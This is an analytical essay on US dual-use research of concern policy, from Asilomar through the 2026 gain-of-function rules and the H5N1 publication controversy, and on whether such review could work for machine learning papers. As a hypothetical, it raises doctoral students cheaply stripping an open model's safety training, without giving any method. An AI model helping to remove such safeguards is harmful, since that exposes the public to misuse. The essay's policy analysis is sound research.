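# Dual-use research of concern review as a model for reviewing machine learning papers

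## What dual-use review in the life sciences is and how it developed

Dual-use review is the practice of checking whether someone could use the results of scientific research to cause serious harm. The United States has required it since 2012 for some federally funded biology, chiefly work on dangerous pathogens. Machine learning has no comparable government scheme, although people who mean harm can also find useful methods in its papers. Judging whether biology's system could work for machine learning papers requires understanding that system, and the government replaced most of its rules in July 2026.

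Research is "dual use" when scientists do it for legitimate reasons and other people could use the results for good or ill. Much of science fits that description, but dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a much smaller set. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) reserves the term for life sciences research that experts can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The exact wording has changed from policy to policy. One worry is that germs could escape or go missing. Another, which carries over most naturally to machine learning, is that a reader could use a published method to do damage without ever going near the laboratory that produced it.

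### From Asilomar to the Fink report

The institutions behind dual-use review are older than the concern with misuse. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The year before, leading researchers had asked their colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments. The participants concluded that most of the work could go ahead under containment matched to its risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned that conclusion into the NIH Guidelines. *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*, an article from the CITI Program, a training provider, dates the guidelines to 1976.

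The guidelines gave rise to institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), local bodies that review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They bind institutions through money. As NIH (2026) describes the current rules, compliance is a condition of an NIH award, and an institution must register its committee with the agency. Both features, a committee on the spot and a condition attached to a grant, recur in the dual-use policies. But the biosafety committees existed to prevent accidents. Whether a stranger might misuse a correct and safely obtained result was not their question. (NIH is now revising this layer too. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) put forward a draft that would replace the guidelines, extend them to all biohazards and strengthen the committees.)

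American policy on research results leaned heavily towards openness. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work when national security required control. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. This left very few options between classifying research and publishing it freely. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, but the National Academies note that those laws contain no requirements about disseminating results.

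The report that filled the gap came in 2004 from a committee of the National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its title was *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, and everyone calls it the Fink report. It named seven "experiments of concern", which deserved a review before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs;
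- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen easier to transmit;
- change the range of hosts it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

The list describes results and does not name organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026) observes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy were already on the list. He is a virologist who welcomes the new policy, and he was writing for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research. The Fink committee wanted to build on the existing review system for recombinant DNA, to leave decisions about publication largely to scientists and journals, and to have a national board advise on both.

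The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2005, and it only makes recommendations. In 2007 the board proposed a general framework for overseeing dual-use biology, including a definition of DURC. The government did not put such a review process in place until 2012.

### The policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024

The government acted only after a public row over two papers on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a history, RAND Corporation analyst Epstein (2025) argues that the row exposed the lack of any general American policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. In March 2012 the government revived the board's old proposal and made it policy. A project drew special scrutiny if it involved one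 of 15 listed agents and scientists could reasonably expect one of seven listed effects. The funding agency then considered whether the work met the definition of DURC and, if it did, weighed risks against benefits and reviewed a plan to reduce the risks. The following month a new charter ended the NSABB's role in reviewing specific experiments, so the board could not easily review another case like the H5N1 papers.

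The 2012 policy applied to the agencies that fund research. The 2014 policy added duties for the institutions that carry it out and introduced the institutional review entity (IRE), the local body that judges whether a project is DURC. Epstein considered the 2012 policy both broader and shallower than the H5N1 problem, because it covered many other agents and effects but held work that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than work with far smaller stakes.

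Separate rules developed for the pandemic cases. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a higher-level review for certain H5N1 proposals. In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of safety lapses, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated, and that October the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, though in this debate it usually means making a pathogen more dangerous. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

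The White House published a framework for ending the pause in January 2017, and HHS put it into effect that December. Whether a project needed review depended on the pathogen it would produce, whatever organism the researchers started from. Epstein credits the NSABB with this idea and considers it a significant advance, the first time that risk rather than a list determined what the policy covered. HHS reviewed only four proposals under the framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of another, and turned one down.

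The 2024 policy merged the two lines of policy. Its Category 1 covered DURC in the older sense, with a longer list of agents. Category 2 covered research that might create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed a further review at department level. Epstein regrets that the policy dropped the earlier pandemic rules' ban on building a pathogen that would be very unlikely to cause an outbreak unless somebody built it. The government issued the policy on 6 May 2024 and gave everyone a year to prepare.

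Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that each of these policies reacted to the threat people perceived at the time, though none was put together in haste. That seems right. The policies accumulated in response to particular episodes in microbiology, so anyone who copies them may also copy features that reflect those episodes more than any general theory of dangerous knowledge.

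### What has been in force since May 2025

The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's instructions for the 2024 policy and barred new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category that the order defined by outcomes. In June, NIH suspended existing support for this research. A notice that the University of Maine reproduces gave award holders until 30 June to find and report any such work that NIH had missed.

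The pause was clearly in force, as were the select-agent laws and the NIH Guidelines, but the status of ordinary DURC review is much less clear. In its July 2025 update, the Congressional Research Service (2025) called it unclear whether the policies that the 2024 text was meant to replace still applied in the meantime. Some universities acted as if they did. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which the Texas university approved in January 2026, still describes its review entity as a federal requirement under the dual-use policies. One charter does not show what happened nationwide, but it suggests that local review continued more out of institutional habit than because of clear federal instruction.

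The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies along with the 2017 framework. It comes with a timetable:

| Task | Time allowed | Date it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up a single independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
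| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Institutions set up a review entity and name a responsible contact | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

(An earlier passage of the same policy allows 180 days for agency guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice of 28 July, uses 120.)

There seems to be no public confirmation that agencies have met either deadline. In the July notice, NIH kept all flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review body exist, and its undated *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page describes the same hold. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, summarises the policy and mentions neither guidance nor a functioning review body, though this omission is weak evidence. From what is known, the federal ban exists, but the process for deciding borderline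 cases may not. The 2026 policy has no track record to study, so evidence about how dual-use review works has to come from its predecessors.

### One project, step by step

This example follows the 2024 policy, which set out the fullest version of the review sequence but never took effect. A hypothetical virologist at a state university wants to know why a certain animal virus infects some species but not others. The virus is on the agent list, and one of her planned experiments might allow it to infect more species.

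She makes the first assessment herself by comparing her plan with the list of agents and the list of outcomes. She finds a match on both and tells the federal agency so when she submits her grant proposal. The agency then puts the proposal through its ordinary merit review for scientific quality. It notifies the university that the dual-use process should begin only if it is considering funding the project. This order presumably saves universities a lot of work, since many proposals fail on merit and never reach the dual-use process.

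The university's review entity then checks the researcher's reading of the lists. It also judges whether someone could misapply the knowledge from this experiment to cause serious harm, which cannot be determined from the lists. Suppose it decides that someone could, and places the experiment in Category 1. The agency verifies that decision. The review entity then weighs the experiment's risks against its benefits and drafts a risk mitigation plan, the written conditions under which she may do the work and communicate it. The plan might restrict access to the laboratory or set in advance how much detail her papers will give.

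The file goes back to the agency, which decides whether the benefits justify the risks. The researcher may not begin the experiment until the agency approves the plan. If the virus had had pandemic potential and the experiment had been expected to make it more dangerous, a panel convened by the agency's parent department would have examined the file first. If a project that looked harmless produces a worrying result halfway through, the researcher has to stop, tell the agency and the university, and go through the assessment then.

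Almost all of this review happens before there is anything to publish. The virologist, her university and her funder each consider the danger before they know the result. The federal government does not separately review her finished manuscript, although the mitigation plan may limit what she can put in it.

The 2026 policy keeps the outline of the earlier review process but changes its purpose. It no longer uses the agent list as the main test, bars all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and sends projects that might fall into that category to the new independent body. Mitigation plans used to set conditions for going ahead with risky work, but now they must show how researchers will keep a project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.

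### How a machine learning result becomes public

Machine learning research comes from universities, companies and often both at once, as when a student takes an internship or a professor holds a second post in industry. Independent researchers also contribute, since much useful work needs only a rented processor and a pretrained model. The most capable models come from a few companies that pay for the research themselves. Academic groups do use public grants, but a grant often supports a broad programme over several years and may not mention the particular experiment that ends up in a paper. Many projects have first results within a week of the initial idea.

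Machine learning researchers can release a paper, code and model weights, together or separately. The paper explains the method and reports the tests. Other people can use the code to run the method. The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer's help. Researchers usually post the paper as a preprint, before peer review, on arXiv, the server most of the field uses. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not referee it, and it is commonly public within days. Code typically goes on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face, two websites where anyone can open an account and publish files. Researchers can later delete the files they posted, but not the copies other people have made.

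Peer review happens alongside all this or after it. The field's most prestigious outlets are conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whereas in biology they are journals. Authors submit complete papers by a fixed deadline, and volunteer reviewers judge them over the next few months. The largest conferences now handle roughly twenty thousand submissions a year. Reviewers mostly look at whether a paper is new, correct and interesting, though some conferences can refer a troubling one to ethics reviewers. If a paper is rejected, its preprint stays online. Companies may skip the conference and release a model with a technical report, or sell access to the model while keeping its weights and method private.

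Suppose that two doctoral students find a cheap way to remove the safety training that makes a publicly available language model refuse dangerous requests. Their work could help developers build stronger safeguards, but it could also help someone who wants a model that refuses nothing. No funder has read a proposal for the experiment. Their university's ethics board reviews research on human subjects, and the study has none. The biosafety committee has no reason to know about it. The students could post the paper, the code and an altered model on the same evening, and the first outsider with a formal duty to assess the work might be a conference reviewer who reads the paper weeks later.

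This contrast has exceptions. Biologists post preprints too, and many machine learning papers contain nothing an attacker could use, or describe methods that only a company with enormous computing resources could repeat. The larger difference arises before publication. The virologist needed a grant, a suitable laboratory, biological materials and several people's permission to get her result, so dual-use review could be added to steps she had to take anyway. The two students had to take hardly any such steps. Anyone who downloads their altered model also has the finished product, whereas someone repeating the virologist's experiment still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it.

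## The H5N1 papers of 2011–12 and the review of finished manuscripts

A dispute over two finished experiments prompted the 2012 policy. Two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals and had written up their methods. The American government then had to decide what, if anything, to do about the manuscripts. The case is probably the fullest test so far of reviewing research at the last stage before publication, which is also when a machine learning conference would first see it.

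H5N1 had worried health officials since 1997, when it was first detected in people in Asia. About 60% of people with known infections had died, but nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from birds. It rarely passed between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread that way. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each tried to find out. Both groups used ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research, and NIH funded both projects.

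Neither project had evaded the rules. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Dutch academy of sciences, recalled that Fouchier had obtained his NIH funding four or five years before the controversy. Fouchier's laboratory had raised its containment level for the work, and he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen said that nobody ever told Fouchier he had broken a rule, and that the trouble began only when he wanted to publish.

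### From a conference talk to publication

Fouchier announced his team's results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011 and called some of them "very bad news". The two groups submitted their papers in October, according to NSABB (2012). Fouchier's went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The journals' editors, the peer reviewers and officials in Washington saw that someone might misuse the work, and the government asked the NSABB for advice. The board received both manuscripts in November.

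NIH announced the board's advice on 20 December. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to say more about the public health purpose of the work and the safety precautions. HHS agreed, and passed the advice to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations". The plan depended on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, which NIH said in its statement the government was working on. The statement is among the official documents in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's workshop summary, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

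On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. It lasted a year, as Epstein recounts. Meanwhile, the journals agreed to hold the papers back. NSABB members had also discussed a pause on communicating such results, and raised the idea again in an article in *Science* on 31 January. They wrote that their advice was unanimous and had no precedent in the life sciences, and compared the moment to Asilomar and to the position of nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

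The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They concluded that redacting them was not a viable option and said they preferred full disclosure for public health reasons. But they wanted the research explained to the public and its safety reviewed first.

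Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the NSABB met again behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March. This time the members questioned both authors, heard from foreign health officials and flu experts, and received a classified security briefing. They reversed themselves. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, they recommended communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, once he had made some scientific clarifications. (Accounts of the case often give the first vote as 18–0. The board had 18 voting members, so the figure is presumably right, but the board itself wrote only "unanimously".)

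The government announced its decision on 19 April. NIH's director and the health secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's timeline.

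### Why redaction failed

Redaction requires a version of the paper that is safe for everyone and a way of getting the rest to those who should have it. If a flu laboratory in a country with infected poultry wanted the withheld mutations so that it could look for them in local samples, somebody would have to decide whether the laboratory qualified, send it the data securely and stop everyone who worked there from passing the data on. In February 2012 nobody had that job. The WHO group asked who could take it on and under what criteria, but found no arrangement that anyone could set up quickly. Some participants called the practical problems insurmountable.

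The law made it harder to share the full manuscripts only with approved readers. As the National Academies explain, the Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless the records are classified or otherwise exempt. If the government had kept the full manuscripts on file, it might have had to release them to anyone who asked. Under export controls, if an agency decides that the redacted part of a study should not leave the country, the researcher may also need a licence before showing it to a foreign colleague, even one who works in the United States. Most of the laboratories with the best claim to the H5N1 data were abroad, and so was one of the two authors.

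The attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had announced his first results in Malta before any security board had seen the manuscript. He later stopped discussing the disputed details in public, van der Bruggen said, but by then other scientists knew what he had achieved and roughly how. The WHO group noted that neither team had used novel methods, and some of its members thought a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what the editors had removed. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because a better system for vetting readers might have solved the problem of access but would not have stopped experts from filling in the gaps themselves.

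By March the board's members disagreed about whether the revised papers described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The case for redaction depended on this question of fact, and all the members had the same text and the same briefings. The majority thought that the changes described did not appear to produce such a virus, so they considered the papers "not immediately enabling". The six dissenters concluded from Fouchier's revised paper that his modified virus spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, since his group had used less virulent strains.

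Withholding information can work when the authors want to do it. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism but withheld its genetic information, because they knew of no antidote to its toxin. According to the National Academies, existing antitoxins were later found to work. The decision to withhold did not require a board or a vote, but it too depended on a judgement about danger that new evidence overturned.

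### What the board and the governments could compel

The NSABB could only advise, so it could not make authors cut a paragraph, make a journal delay an issue, or stop anyone from posting a manuscript online. In 2005, the board reviewed two papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and suggested changes to the text. *Science* published one of the papers without making those changes. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor at the time, wrote that officials deserved a thoughtful hearing but could not block a paper merely because they found it sensitive. He argued that the government should classify a paper if it was too dangerous to publish.

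That same year an HHS official asked another journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, to hold back a paper with a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper while the two sides met. The academy's council then published it as originally accepted, alongside a commentary.

Classification was the government's only real power over the content of a paper, and it suited flu research poorly. The executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. It also rules out classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons information, which officials can classify even if the government does not own it. Biology has no equivalent law, which is an important difference from 1940s physics. Grant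 terms added little, because most federal grants for unclassified work rely on the scientist to contact the government if she thinks her results deserve classification.

The board still had influence. Both journals waited for months and both authors rewrote their papers. NIH was paying for the research, the moratorium had put the whole field under scrutiny, and an editor who had ignored a unanimous warning about a possible pandemic would have found that hard to justify. But the influence lasted only as long as everyone chose to cooperate. After the second vote, *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said he intended to publish as soon as possible, subject to any outstanding legal issues, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

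Only the Dutch government used legal force. It had no law for stopping a publication, but European export rules require a licence before certain sensitive knowledge leaves the European Union, so it demanded that Fouchier apply for one before sending his paper to *Science*, an American journal. Slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, available from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe the licence as the only instrument the government thought it had. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier said that his work qualified, that the demand amounted to censorship and that applying would set a precedent. GBH's *bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported that he had considered sending the paper without permission, which could have brought him up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, and the government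 granted the licence before the end of the month.

Erasmus went to court anyway, to establish that scientists don't need such a licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, holding that exceptions to the export rules should be read strictly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research (CIDRAP News, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). In the summer of 2015 (22 June according to the slides, 15 July according to Arms Control Law), an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The appeal judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing to complain about, because it had asked for a licence and received one, and that the lower court should not have heard the case.

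After three years of litigation, no Dutch court ruling that still stands settles whether the H5N1 work was basic research, or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. The government told parliament that the decision left its export controls intact, in an answer published in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. Van der Bruggen thought that most people read the decision the same way, and that a scientist who objects next time should sue before applying for a licence. He also pointed out that Fouchier might formally have needed no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, although readers all over the world could have seen the paper within minutes.

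### The argument over publishing in full

The NSABB's first position was stronger than its quick reversal suggests. Its members feared a pandemic worse than that of 1918, and they thought the world was badly unprepared for one. They wanted to publish the finding that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because health officials needed to know it, but to withhold the methods. In their view, the methods would add little to the warning and would save an attacker a great deal of work.

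Supporters of full publication replied that if surveillance laboratories knew which mutations to look for, they could recognise a worrying strain in poultry sooner, and governments could choose better vaccines to stockpile. The WHO group accepted this argument in February, and most of the NSABB accepted it in March. Kawaoka believed the board had changed its mind because it better understood what the work meant for public health. He and Fouchier had defended the research as safe and important throughout, even while they agreed to pause it.

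The dissenters doubted that the benefit would arrive soon. They argued that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so attention to the published mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that the surveillance system of 2012 could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. Both objections are good, and the majority partly conceded the first by calling for more research to validate the idea.

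There was also a diplomatic argument for publication. Both teams had received their virus samples through a WHO network, which affected countries supply on the understanding that they will share in the benefits. The majority feared that those countries would see the United States as hoarding information they needed and might cooperate less in future. The dissenters agreed that cooperation mattered but did not think it required publishing this particular paper.

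How the board framed its choice probably mattered as much as any of these arguments. It started from a presumption of openness and would support restrictions only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant threat in the near term, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Members who thought the papers would not soon help an attacker therefore had little reason to restrict them, even if the benefits were modest, while members who valued science just as much could favor restricting Fouchier's paper because they thought it would help one.

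The board did not name the six dissenters, but Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, is usually counted among them. He did sign the January article in *Science* that defended redaction.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the reversal was right. The board said that additional information had changed its balance of risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Some of that information was in the revised papers, which anyone can now read, but some was unpublished epidemiology and some came from the classified briefing. Authors who want to publish also have every reason to make their results sound less alarming when they revise. I know of no evidence that Fouchier or Kawaoka did this, and the first manuscripts may simply have been unclear. Still, a committee that works from a manuscript depends heavily on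 how the authors describe the danger.

There is no public sign that anyone has misused either paper, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe. The National Academies found no public report of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States between the anthrax letters of 2001 and their own study in 2017, so a few years without an incident were likely whatever the board decided.

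Many critics thought the experiments themselves were too dangerous to do, because the modified virus might escape. Editing the papers could not reduce that risk, since the viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Wisconsin.

### What a machine learning paper would share with the case, and what it would lack

Kawaoka's paper appeared about four and a half months after NIH announced the first recommendation, and Fouchier's about six. Ordinary revision would have taken some of that time, but the delay was still long for two papers that, when published, contained most of what the board had wanted to withhold. The board learned from this and urged scientists and officials to deal with dual-use problems early in a project, well before a manuscript exists.

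A review at a machine learning conference would begin from the same weak position. Before a reviewer opened the paper, the authors would already have their result and a strong interest in getting credit for it, and colleagues might have heard about it in a talk or a group chat. The abstract alone might reveal most of the secret. Once the two students who stripped a model of its safety training announce that this can be done cheaply, a competent rival can guess where to start. Other groups may be close to the same result anyway, just as two flu laboratories reached similar results by different routes. The people who most need the details, such as developers of other models and outside safety testers, work in many countries and for many employers, so vetting them would be no easier than vetting flu laboratories.

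A machine learning review, however, could not rely on journals to delay publication. The editors of two journals were willing to hold the H5N1 manuscripts for several months in 2011 and 2012, but a conference cannot hold back a paper that is already on a preprint server. American law would not have stopped the flu researchers from posting their papers online too, but they had good reasons not to, including their reputations and their NIH funding. Machine learning researchers seldom have such reasons to wait.

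The H5N1 researchers were also few enough to organise. Thirty-nine of them signed a letter announcing a pause, and the American agencies that funded or conducted such work said they would respect it. A letter from any 39 researchers seems very unlikely to halt work on removing safety training from language models, because that field is so easy to enter.

The volume of machine learning papers is another difficulty. The NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and reviewing two of them took much of a year and involved the WHO and two governments. Even initial screening flags few papers in biology. The American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies that only 0.04% of the manuscripts submitted to its journals each year mention an agent on the dual-use list, and that it rejects none on those grounds alone. At the same rate, reviewers for a conference with twenty thousand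 submissions would have to look closely at eight. But machine learning has no agreed list to screen against, so there is no reason to expect the same rate, and the true number could be far higher.

Machine learning reviewers would have an easier task in one respect, because they can often run the attack a paper describes. Nobody could test whether Fouchier's virus would spread between people, so the NSABB's members had to infer this from experiments on ferrets. Reviewers of an attack on a language model could see within days whether it works, how much skill it takes and what the altered model will then do. Their results would hold only for the models they tried, and a more capable one might come out the following month, but they could still settle by testing some disputes that the NSABB had to settle by voting.

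Machine learning authors can also release only part of their work. When the journals published the H5N1 papers, the viruses themselves stayed in secure laboratories. The nearest equivalent would be to publish the paper but withhold the code or the altered weights. That would deter people who can download a file but could not rebuild it from a description. It would do much less against a skilled team, and nothing when the attack is a few sentences that anyone could copy from the paper.

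## The "directly misapplied" test and general-purpose machine learning results

The NSABB's members split over Fouchier's paper largely because they disagreed about whether it would soon help an attacker. The official definition of DURC depends on much the same judgement. Under the 2012 policy, research was of concern only if someone could "directly" misapply what it produced, and the word "directly" did much to keep the category small. Machine learning papers mostly describe methods and models with many uses, so anyone who applies the definition to them has to decide how direct the route to misuse must be.

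### Three wordings

*Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office that prepares for health emergencies, gives the 2012 definition in full. Under both this definition and its 2024 successor, research is judged "based on current understanding". ASPR confirms in its FAQ that the 2014 policy kept the 2012 definition.

In 2024 the U.S. government replaced "directly" with a longer phrase and deleted "broad". In 2026 it defined a different category, dangerous gain-of-function research, and stopped referring to misapplication.

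| | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the research produces | Knowledge, information, products or technologies | The same | One of seven listed outcomes, from work with a biological agent |
| How likely that must be | "Reasonably anticipated" | "Reasonably anticipated", meaning a non-trivial likelihood | The research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" the outcome |
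| How harm follows | Someone could "directly" misapply the product | Someone could misapply it "with no, or only minor, modification" | No route specified |
| How serious the harm must be | A significant threat with broad potential consequences | A significant threat with potential consequences | Significant negative societal consequences, which can include an information hazard |

The word "directly" goes back at least to July 2006, when a working group used it in NSABB's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006). According to NSABB, the full board approved its criteria the same month. In *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools taken from its 2007 framework, the board explained that it wanted a threshold that would identify the research with the highest potential for misuse, since most biology arguably has some.

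To judge whether a result could be "directly" misapplied, the board told reviewers to consider whether a misuser would have to combine the information with something else and, if so, whether that other thing was already available. A result can therefore count as direct without being a finished weapon, even if it is several steps from harm, provided that anyone can take those steps with what is already on sale or in print. If the only remaining step requires a machine that nobody has built, the result might not count.

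The 2024 wording looks like an attempt to spell this out, but the policy doesn't define "minor". A modification could be minor because it changes very little or because it takes very little work, and one doesn't imply the other. A small genetic change may take months to make and check, whereas a programmer can edit one line in a minute and completely change what a program does. For machine learning, the amount of work seems the better measure, because it is the obstacle to misuse.

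Under the 2024 policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. They don't need to be confident that it will happen, and they can disregard outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Read literally, the test requires experts to expect that the research will yield knowledge someone *could* misapply, not that anyone will misapply it. The NSABB's tools blur this distinction by having reviewers estimate how likely it is that the information could be used to pose a threat. The literal reading is more practical, since virologists can predict the result of an experiment far better than what a terrorist will do, but it also makes the test easier to meet.

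Under the 2026 policy, by contrast, a project can qualify because the researchers are trying to produce a listed outcome, have produced one, or are at substantial risk of producing one. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, criticizes ethical debates about AI for focusing on researchers' intentions and overlooking how harm arises later, as research circulates and other people repurpose it. The 2026 wording partly avoids this mistake, since good intentions do not exempt a project. But it does little to address repurposing, because it concerns what happens to the biological agent and does not mention what readers might do.

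The government does not define "substantial risk". It keeps the old account of a non-trivial likelihood, but attaches it to the phrase "has the potential". The most likely reading is that a project with a non-trivial chance of a listed outcome goes to the new independent review body, while one with a substantial chance cannot receive federal money. Applying the 2026 category too broadly is therefore more serious than it was with DURC, because it can end a project. Overusing the DURC label mostly created paperwork, since the NSABB had insisted that the label did not mean that scientists should abandon the research or keep it secret. Perhaps for this reason, the government tells reviewers in a footnote to weigh any contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the harm. In the 2024 process, benefits were considered only after the institution had decided that the research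 was DURC.

An information hazard is the danger that true information, once it spreads, will help someone cause harm. The 2026 policy lists it among the negative consequences without defining it, so the policy can still cover publication even though it no longer uses the word "misapplied". It is an odd item on the list because it is only the possibility of harm, whereas a surge in hospital admissions, another of the policy's examples, is an actual harm. Read broadly, the consequences clause would exclude very little, since almost any account of how to make a pathogen more dangerous could help somebody repeat the work. The more important limit for machine learning is that the definition excludes any paper that doesn't involve a biological agent, however hazardous the paper is.

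### Questions for a reviewer

Nobody can apply "directly" or "minor" to a real paper without breaking them up. The NSABB's tools contain about a dozen questions on risk, and most of them come down to these:

- How many steps lie between the result and the harm?
- What else would a misuser need, including skill, equipment and information, and could they get it?
- How severe and widespread could the harm be?
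- How much does the paper add to what is already public?

The board also wanted to know how soon the misuse could happen and whether countermeasures existed. It admitted that any answer would be subjective and depend on the reviewer's knowledge and experience.

A result can be easy to misuse without being very harmful. A trick that makes a chatbot insult its users takes no further steps and no skill, but the harm is trivial. This is why the official texts put so much weight on the size of the harm. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, DURC merits special attention because of the magnitude of the potential consequences of misuse. The NSABB was concerned with threats to populations rather than individuals.

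Much of the misuse of machine learning harms people one at a time, as when a fraudster clones the voice of somebody's grandson. Software makes such fraud easy to repeat, and a million small frauds might add up to harm that a government would call significant. None of the three policies contains a rule for adding up small harms, presumably because their drafters were thinking about outbreaks.

The answers can also change over time. Hähnel, in *Conceptualizing dual use*, raises the possibility that dual use is not a property of technologies at all, and argues that several factors together turn something into a real dual-use good. One such factor is the availability of missing parts, which can change even though the original paper does not. For example, a method that needed a supercomputer when it was published may run on a rented processor a few years later.

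### A cheaper way to train models

Suppose a research group finds a way to train any machine learning model at half the usual cost. To do harm with it, someone would have to choose a purpose, collect data, pay for the training and then use the finished model. The method helps with every possible misuse rather than a specific one. It is not DURC under the 2012 wording. It is not DURC under the 2024 wording either, because a misuser would use the method to build something else, not modify the method into something harmful. The 2026 definition does not apply because there is no biological agent.

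The test is clear here only because the directness requirement decides the case before reviewers consider the other questions. The method may be entirely new, so the paper could add a great deal to public knowledge. The potential harm has no obvious upper limit because it depends on what other people decide to train.

A reviewer could reasonably try to work out who gains from a method that lowers training costs. If it cuts the cost of training a certain dangerous model from $10 million to $5 million, it matters most to people whose budgets fall between those figures. But the reviewer would need to know what such a model costs, what it can do and which groups have that much money, and none of this is in the paper.

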